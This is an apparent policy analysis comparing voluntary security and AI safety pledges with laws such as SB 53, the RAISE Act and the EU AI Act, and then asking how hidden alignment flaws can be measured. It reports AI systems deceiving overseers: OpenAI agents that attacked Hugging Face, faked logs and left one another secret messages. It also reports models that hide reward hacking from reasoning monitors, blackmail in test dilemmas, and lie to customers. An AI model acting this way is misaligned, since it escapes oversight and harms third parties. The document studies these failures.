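Companies can still drop most of the promises they made in 2023 and 2024 without breaking any law, but the UK, the European Union and some US states have made a few of the same goals legal duties.

| Law | What it demands | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime | No shared default passwords on consumer devices | Office for Product Safety and Standards | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | April 2024 |
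| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited flaws, and later the handling of all known flaws | National market authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | September 2026 for reports, December 2027 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | State attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
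| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

No company is publicly known to have paid a fine under any of the five.

### Default passwords in the UK

The PSTI regime took effect on 29 April 2024, nine days before CISA launched its pledge. It covers consumer products that connect to a network, such as cameras and routers. Each device must have its own password or let its owner set one, and makers cannot number the passwords in sequence.

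The British rule is much stricter than the pledge, which accepts any measurable reduction in default passwords. But the two hardly overlap, because the pledge leaves out consumer products. A company selling business software with one password for every customer would fall short of the pledge's goal without breaching the British rule.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) can order a company to fix a product, stop selling it or recall it. According to the law firm Cooley, a company can face daily fines of up to £20,000 while a breach continues, on top of the maximum fine. OPSS says in its guidance that it may publish details of a failure even if it takes no other action. CISA declined to publish details of failures to meet the pledge.

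A shared password is a hidden defect, since the device works normally until an attacker tries the password. The law requires makers to remove this defect before sale, and an inspector can check by buying two devices and comparing their passwords. The other two duties, as listed by the standards body BSI (2024), only require makers to explain how to report security problems and to state the minimum period for which the product will get security updates. A maker can meet both duties and still sell a device with many flaws that nobody has looked for.

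### Reporting and fixing flaws in the EU

Until recently, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary information sharing, according to *Get Ready*, a guide from the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities.

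For an exploited vulnerability, the company has to act in three steps:

1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy.

The reports go through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A national response team receives each report and normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries, but the European Commission says the team can delay this in exceptional cases on security grounds. A list of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to attackers.

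The CVE records that the pledge asks for are public and can cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet. The EU report must be filed much sooner, but it goes to the authorities and is required only once an attack has exposed the flaw. Sophos's promise to publish every serious flaw its staff find therefore goes further than the reporting duty in one respect.

The rest of the Act applies from December 2027. Makers will then have to:

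- ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities,
- keep a list of the software components they use,
- test their products regularly, and
- fix vulnerabilities without delay.

Regular testing is the most important of these duties for hidden defects. If the Act only banned known vulnerabilities, a maker could comply by not looking for any. The testing duty partly prevents this, but its effect will depend largely on how much testing the authorities consider enough.

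The Act's reporting duties start on 11 September 2026. The appeal in the companies' August open letter for companies to fix weaknesses in their own software corresponds to duties that start in 2027. News coverage has sometimes confused the two dates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence*, wrote that the Act would make much of what the letter requested mandatory from 11 September. The article that sets the Act's fines applies only from December 2027, so for the first 15 months a company that fails to report breaks the law without risking those fines.

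### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 turned the central promise of the Seoul summit into law. A large frontier developer, which the law defines partly by annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists three violations: failing to publish a required document, making a statement that the law prohibits, and not following one's own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, far below the European maximums, although a company could commit several violations.

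California lets each company decide what a good framework contains. According to the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to adopt a voluntary safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

Johnston's group, The Midas Project, made the first public allegation of a violation in February 2026. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed this. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

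The dispute shows that the law gives companies an incentive to write vague rules, because a company accused of breaking a vague rule can argue about what it meant. California could weaken this incentive by setting minimum standards for frameworks, but legislators would then have to settle questions that nobody yet knows how to answer well, judging by SaferAI's scores.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, the state's emergency services agency, within 15 days. A Cal OES official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack had seemed an obvious case for reporting.

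Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. California, New York and Illinois, which has a similar law called SB 315, define reportable incidents identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but two further conditions apply:

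- The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out.
- It must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the attack met any of these conditions, and thought the catastrophic risk condition was the hardest to satisfy. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger than it was when Snow spoke, but they do not establish whether the attack met the catastrophic risk condition.

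Their broader objection is that the law gets the order wrong. A company has to report an incident only if it already knows that the incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, yet the reports are supposed to help governments find this out. This is a serious weakness for alignment flaws, because a developer may never have to report a model that repeatedly deceives it in small ways.

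One provision reaches further by requiring large developers to send Cal OES confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. A flaw in an unreleased model could appear in these summaries before it harms anyone. The public would not see it, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. From 2027 Cal OES will publish a report on the incidents reported to it, but Johnson (2025) noted in CalMatters that the report will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved.

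Outsiders cannot easily tell how well SB 53 is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law's approach of letting companies design their safety practices while the government checks their claims. It also concludes that California will need better evaluation and fuller incident reports. SB 53 does not require independent audits, so the state currently relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say.

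New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet been able to enforce it. Its main duty, as the law firm Davis Polk summarises it, is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. The most promising difference from California's law is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could specify what a framework or report must contain without waiting for another law, which is close to what Arnold and Llerena recommend.

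The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules, barely a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). The order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and called for a federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress had not passed an override by early December 2026, so both state laws still stood. The administration preferred self-regulation, and companies were starting to adopt its new safety framework just as California was demanding documents from OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

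### The EU's code for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security.

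That chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments did, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It also lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Most of the frameworks that METR compared did not list that risk, so the Code requires more on alignment flaws than most companies had volunteered.

The Commission can also demand documents, examine a model and order a company to withdraw it. Neither CISA nor the governments at Seoul had any comparable power. The Commission could begin imposing fines on 2 August 2026, so we can infer little from four months without a public fine. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

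### When a false statement is itself unlawful

A company can face legal action for lying about its security even where no law requires it to keep its promises. A promise such as "We will work towards wider use of MFA" does not become false merely because the work fails. But "All our administrators use MFA" is a statement of fact, and if it is untrue, anyone who relied on it may have been misled. In the United States, securities law protects investors from such false statements, and consumer law protects customers.

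The best-known test of this route is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. In an attack discovered in December 2020, hackers linked to Russia hid malicious code in the company's updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described good password and access-control practices. The SEC alleged that staff knew the company's actual practices were much worse.

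In July 2024 federal judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He threw out the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their praise for the company's security was too general for investors to rely on. He let the fraud claim about the Security Statement go ahead because that page made specific factual claims. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case for good, before any court had decided whether the page's claims were fraudulent. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases.

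SolarWinds therefore paid no penalty to the SEC, and the case is a weak precedent. Under the reasoning of the 2024 ruling, though, a progress report on a voluntary commitment carries more legal risk if it gives a figure for MFA adoption than if it celebrates a "culture of security", so a cautious lawyer may prefer the vaguer wording. A company runs little risk by publishing accurate figures, but it has to be sure that they are accurate.

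California is trying a similar route against OpenAI. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also alleges that the company did not follow its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

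The complaint's first page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements as well as violations of other laws, and it allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither the unfair competition law nor SB 53 has yet led to a judgment against a frontier developer over a safety promise.

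Other plaintiffs have taken the same approach. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly for "falsely assuring users" that ChatGPT was safe. In November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now run xAI's business, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). That law also requires private plaintiffs like them to show that they lost money or property.

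Liability for false statements usually applies to a hidden defect only after an event, such as the attacks on SolarWinds' customers and on Hugging Face, reveals a gap between what a company said and what it did. A lawsuit can then bring out internal documents that no progress report would contain. Liability can also deter companies from falsely claiming to have searched for flaws, but it gives them no reason to start searching.

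### Did the promises prepare these laws or delay them?

The PSTI regime is the clearest case of a voluntary text becoming law. The Trusted Computing Group's *Regulatory Reflections* traces it to a code of practice for smart devices that the British government published in 2018. The code's first three guidelines were to have no default passwords, to let outsiders report flaws, and to keep software updated. The law covers all three but weakens the third, requiring makers only to state how long they will provide updates. The legal duty took effect five and a half years after the code was published, and until then companies could still sell devices with shared passwords.

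Parts of the AI commitments became law faster. California's SB 53 made safety frameworks mandatory 16 months after the Seoul summit and two years after Anthropic published the first one. The Seoul commitments probably helped SB 53, because legislators could point to frameworks that companies already had, which made it harder for those companies to call the requirement impossible.

They may also have helped to limit it. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later signed SB 53, which has neither requirement. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have brought state policy forward by about two years. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying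 so, but mandatory audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to inspect its testing environment before the attack.

This does not show that voluntary promises caused the delay. Eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 because they thought the risks it addressed were hypothetical, and industry lobbied against it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*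 (2026). Companies could have made all these arguments without the voluntary promises.

The complaint is more convincing when it is about the law's content. Once companies had agreed to publish frameworks, a law requiring them to do so was the easiest one to pass, and a governor who signed it could say that the state had acted. Companies had not promised the harder parts, such as audits and minimum standards, and were more likely to resist them. An incident has since moved OpenAI further than two years of voluntary commitments had. The company originally opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

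Neither reading has much support in the case of business software. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, before CISA began its Secure by Design campaign, so the pledge cannot have led to it. In the United States, no comparable law followed the pledge, but none had been close to passing when the pledge launched. ITPro suggested at the time that the pledge could win the industry's support without the threat of legislation. Without that threat, companies also had less reason to worry about what would happen if the pledge failed.

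## How far each promise reaches defects that nobody sees

Each of the three promises commits companies to look for flaws, publish documents, or hold back a product that is too dangerous. None sets a target for the number of hidden defects in a product.

| Question | Secure by Design pledge | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Seven security goals, one of which concerns the number of hidden flaws | Eight commitments, including testing and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | Set limits for severe risks, and do not build or release a model that exceeds them |
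| What is the measure? | Each company chooses | None | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| What is the deadline? | One year from signing | None | February 2025 for the safety framework, none for the rest |
| Who reports? | The company, if it made progress | The company, for each significant new model | The company, which can leave out dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
| Who checks? | Not CISA | Nobody officially, though academics later tried | Nobody officially, though METR and others read the frameworks |
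| What happens on failure? | Bad publicity, if anyone notices | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, and since 2026 a possible fine in California for a large developer that breaks its own framework |

The Seoul text obliges a company to stop, but only for severe risks, and the pledge has no such requirement. Reducing the number of ordinary flaws is a goal only in the pledge, where it is the most cautiously worded one.

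### Four companies that made all three promises

Ten companies made both the White House and Seoul AI commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. At least four of them also signed the Secure by Design pledge. The Fast Mode named Google, IBM and Amazon's cloud division among the first 68 signatories, and Microsoft signed too. Salesforce signed the pledge and the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones.

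Studying one company's behavior under three differently worded promises avoids some of the problems of comparing a large company with a small one.

| Company | Under the pledge | White House score | Under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Report on all seven goals, with figures for vulnerability classes | 77% | Framework, scored 20% |
| Microsoft | One-year review, with few adoption figures | 73% | Framework, scored 18% |
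| Amazon | Announcements and one figure on MFA | 67% | Framework, scored 18% |
| IBM | No report on CISA's page in June 2025 | 53% | Summary of existing practices, no framework |

The White House scores come from Wang and colleagues, and the framework scores come from SaferAI's researchers, who used a much harsher scale. Only the order of the companies can therefore be compared across the columns. That order hardly changes, as Google did best or nearly best under every promise and IBM did worst. IBM's missing pledge report is weak evidence by itself, because CISA also left Google's full report off the page, but it fits the rest of IBM's record.

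Under both sets of promises, Amazon reported what it had done but left readers unable to judge how much had improved. It gave a figure on MFA without the total number of customers, and it described its red-teaming without giving the results.

This comparison covers only four companies, so it can't settle much, but it suggests that a company's habits matter more than the wording of a promise. The wording mattered more for whether anyone could compare the results. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each published a safety framework, which the Seoul commitments specifically required, and SaferAI could score all three against the same 65 criteria. Nobody could compare their MFA figures this way, because each company had measured something different.

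Under the loosely worded pledge, Google could point to a decade without reported SQL injection flaws in hundreds of applications, but under the stricter Seoul commitments it had only "exploratory" thresholds for misalignment. This difference is due to the available methods rather than the wording of the promises, because Google knows how to recognise and prevent SQL injection, but nobody has an equally good method for alignment flaws.

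### Why the number of reported defects can mislead

For most hidden defects, even a company that wants to be open can only count the ones it knows about. The public sees fewer still:

reported defects = defects present × share found and disclosed

Suppose a software maker halves the number of flaws in its product and also gets much better at finding and disclosing them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
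| Flaws present | 200 | 100 |
| Share found and disclosed | 30% | 80% |
| Flaws reported | 60 | 80 |
| Flaws not reported | 140 | 20 |

The product is much safer, but the maker's public record looks a third worse. With 100 flaws present, the number of reported flaws would have fallen only if the maker had found and disclosed fewer than 60% of them. A rival that left all 200 flaws in place and cut its search until it found only 15% would report 30 flaws, down from 60. A customer who compared the two records would choose the less safe product.

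CISA anticipated this problem when it warned about CVE counts. It regards a short-term rise in CVEs as a success if the company reduces the vulnerability class in the long run.

The distinction between short and long term makes sense mathematically because the share of flaws found cannot go above 100%. Once that share levels off, the reported count rises and falls with the number of flaws. If the maker in the example halved its flaws again, to 50, and still disclosed 80% of them, it would report 40. But CISA does not say how long the short term might last, so a company whose products are getting worse could use the same explanation for several years.

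AI tools complicate this further by raising the share of defects found in many products at once. If most of these defects are old, as Zabierek and Lord argue, a jump in CVEs in 2026 is weak evidence that programmers are now writing worse software.

The formula also shows what each promise can change. Under the pledge, work on vulnerability classes reduces the number of flaws, a disclosure policy helps outsiders find more of them, and the goal on CVE records gets more of them disclosed. A company that did well on all three could see its count rise or fall. CISA also wants more companies to issue their own CVE records, which could speed up disclosure but leaves the decision to disclose with the company whose product is flawed.

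The White House commitments mostly concern the share of defects that are found and disclosed, through red-teaming, rewards and public reports. The Seoul commitments can reduce the number of severe flaws in released models, but they do not reach the many flaws that fall well below a company's risk limit.

Someone who wants to know how many defects remain therefore has to estimate the share found. One method is to have two teams search the same product separately. Suppose one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50 flaws, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, the product contains about 100, and about 20 are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, or if the teams use the same tools and miss the same things. A customer would still learn more from it than from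 either team's count alone, but none of the three promises includes anything like it.

### How an AI model can look better while getting worse

Google published a clear example of the opposite error in October 2026. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning partly to catch "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the intended task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

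The results are in the model's safety report, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 888 of them. A 26% rise would bring the total to 1,260. If it did not mention 36.4% of those, it would mention about 801. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would count about 10% fewer shortcuts, although the model was taking 26% more. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459.

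This calculation is rough because it treats signs of shortcuts as a count of shortcuts. It also explains why the 61% figure should be read with care. That figure describes how often certain words appeared, and the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed probably fell by much less. A monitor that searched for those words would have given the most misleading result.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning. The model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since models can learn those from ordinary rewards. The run was small and not part of any production model. But OpenAI had found in 2025 that models under similar pressure learn to hide their intentions, as thezvi explained in *The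 Most Forbidden Technique*, so Google's result is unlikely to be a fluke. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Cheng also pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters because developers use that reasoning to monitor it. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures it did not exist yet. People find almost none of the flaws that have no test.

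Training can also spoil an existing test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then tried several kinds of extra training, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour on the test |
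|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Separate automated audits found a difference between the methods in the last two rows, which look equally good in the table. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits. Training on the advice produced the best audit results, although it used a small fraction of the data and the advice looked much less like the test. Without the audits, the researchers would have had little reason to prefer the advice.

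The same thing happened in a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment". In the formula, the share of defects that the test finds falls, while the number of defects hardly changes.

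The result for the advice data is encouraging because it suggests that better training can reduce alignment flaws in situations the developer did not anticipate. But it may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), who leads a team at the same company, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

### What software has that alignment lacks

Software makers can learn from one another's mistakes because CWE codes give them a common way to describe the causes. When one company finds a bug in its product, others can check theirs for the same kind of mistake. Alignment researchers have terms such as "reward hacking" and "deception", but these mostly describe what a model did, not why. Two models might cheat on the same programming test but need different fixes, because one was trained with rewards for any code that passed and the other misunderstood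 the instructions.

Researchers have started to study causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that people can compare numbers instead of arguing about causes. It came out on 3 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether developers will agree on a list of causes that resembles the CWE.

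Developers can sometimes find the cause of a single flaw. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude 4's training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, whereas in the dilemmas it could act on its own. Adding tools to the training tasks substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even when the tools didn't help with the task. Other developers could check their own training for the same gap, but only if they came across Anthropic's article.

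The public CVE list covers flaws in thousands of software products, though its records vary in quality. AI developers have no shared register where they routinely report alignment flaws.

AI developers publish a good deal on their own. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on cheating, on models exceeding their instructions, and on whether the model notices that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Alignment* page links to a report from 9 October 2026 on unintended things Claude did during evaluations and internal use. But each company decides which cases to include and how to describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether two developers have the same flaw or which has it more often.

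The most important difference is in prevention. Pulla and colleagues describe Cloudflare's philosophy as "prevent, not patch", and software makers can do this for some kinds of flaw. Parametrised queries, for example, stop even SQL injection attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But no single design change would prevent all mistakes in a login system's logic, such as the one behind Fortinet's login bypass.

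Alignment training has no equivalent so far. It makes bad behaviour less likely, but the best results in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments still showed a bad behaviour rate of about 1%, on a test that covered only a few situations. Baum argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) that if a monitor misses some violations, penalties can teach a model to avoid the monitor instead of following the rules.

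For AI models, the closest equivalent to a parametrised query is a restriction outside the model. When OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier training runs, it closed one escape route regardless of the model's tendencies. This limits the harm an alignment flaw can cause, but the flaw remains in the model and may reappear in a product that customers want to connect to the internet.

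### How far evaluations and interpretability fill the gap

Developers look for alignment flaws mainly through evaluations, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Ordinary software tests do not have this weakness, because a buffer overflow is there whether or not anyone is testing the program. OpenAI reports that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A model that passes may have few flaws, or it may have flaws that appear only in real use.

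Developers know about this. Anthropic calls evaluations such as Petri, its automated auditing tool, "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Even with OpenAI's more realistic simulations, the forecast for calculator hacking was about 20 times too low.

A company can at least measure how good its search is, as the two teams in the earlier example could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one attempt. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It aimed to do this for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run on its biological safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

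This goal is better than most of the promises in the pledge or the AI commitments because it has a date and a comparison, and because it concerns how well the company searches for flaws instead of how many it reports. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal was about misuse. Cheng noticed that the company's public roadmap had no goal for alignment, probably because alignment is harder to measure. Anthropic's most checkable promise therefore does not apply to the flaws that are hardest to see.

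Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help because it does not depend on what the model writes or does in a test. Lindsey considers interpretability increasingly urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning silently, their written reasoning will reveal a smaller share of their flaws, even if nobody penalises them for what they write.

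Some of these tools are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Google uses them to catch misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. They take little compute to run, and they worked best when Google paired them with another AI model that read the text. They needed a suitable design and varied training examples to handle unfamiliar inputs. That makes them better suited to known kinds of misuse than to an alignment flaw that nobody has described yet, because there would be no examples to train them on.

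Anthropic also bases its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. The same team has used interpretability to investigate past incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations may show what a model was responding to when it acted. They are closer to accident inquiries than to searches for unknown flaws, but other industries learned which causes to look for from such inquiries.

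For now, interpretability cannot show that a model has no serious alignment flaws. Anthropic's team has moved from seeking a full account of how models work towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. These decisions may well produce more useful monitors, but they also delay the full inspection of models, which would be the closest equivalent to checking a program's source code.

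### Whether AI developers have more reason to look

Akerlof's theory predicts that makers will neglect what customers cannot see. AI developers could reply that an alignment flaw often spoils the product itself. A firewall flaw may not harm the customer for years, until an attacker finds it, whereas a model that cheats on a programming task gives the customer bad code right away.

Alignment flaws can also show up in ordinary use, without an attacker to trigger them. Few users would notice OpenAI's calculator hacking, but a company that handles millions of conversations has plenty of examples in its records. OpenBSD's developers had no such records of their 27-year-old flaw.

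Some evidence suggests that developers respond to this incentive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Commercial pressure should be strongest on these tasks because businesses pay for models to carry them out. Developers have also published much of the best evidence of flaws in their own models, including evidence from Google's training run and Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. Few of the companies that signed the pledge were as open about what had gone wrong.

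But customers can only complain about what they notice, so their pressure works a little like the penalty in Google's training run. It gives developers a reason to remove visible cheating and much less reason to look for hidden cheating. A fall in measured cheating is good news if the tests can also detect shortcuts that the model does not mention. Otherwise, some of the fall may occur because the tests are catching a smaller share of the cheating.

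A model can also harm someone other than the customer who pays for it. *IA caloteira* (Magalhães, October 2026) reported that Gemini 4 had been caught refusing refunds and lying to make a profit. If a real shop used a model that did this, shoppers would object, but the shop would be paying for the model and keeping the money. Similarly, Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

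The commercial argument is therefore strongest for frequent flaws that annoy paying customers, such as a model cheating on a programming task. It is much weaker for flaws that help the customer but harm someone else. It is also weak for rare, severe flaws, because a developer might sell a model for years before losing any business over one.
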